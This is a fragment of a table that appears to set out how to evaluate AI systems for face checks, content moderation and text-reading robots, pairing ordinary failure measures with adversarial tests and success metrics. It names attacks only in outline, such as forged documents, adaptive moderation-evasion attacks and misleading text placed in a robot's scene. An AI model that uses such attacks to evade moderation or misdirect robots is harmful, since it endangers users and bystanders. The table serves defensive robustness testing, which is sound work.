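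| Face and document checks | False matches and false rejections by lighting and camera | Disguises and forged documents, plus norm-bounded attacks if users upload files | Attacker's success rate over all permitted attempts |
| Content moderation | Missed violations and wrongly blocked uploads | Adaptive attacks, both norm-bounded and with visible edits, under realistic query limits | Attacker's success rate over repeated uploads |
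| Robots that can read text | Task failures by condition | A search for misleading text in the scene | Unsafe actions and late responses |
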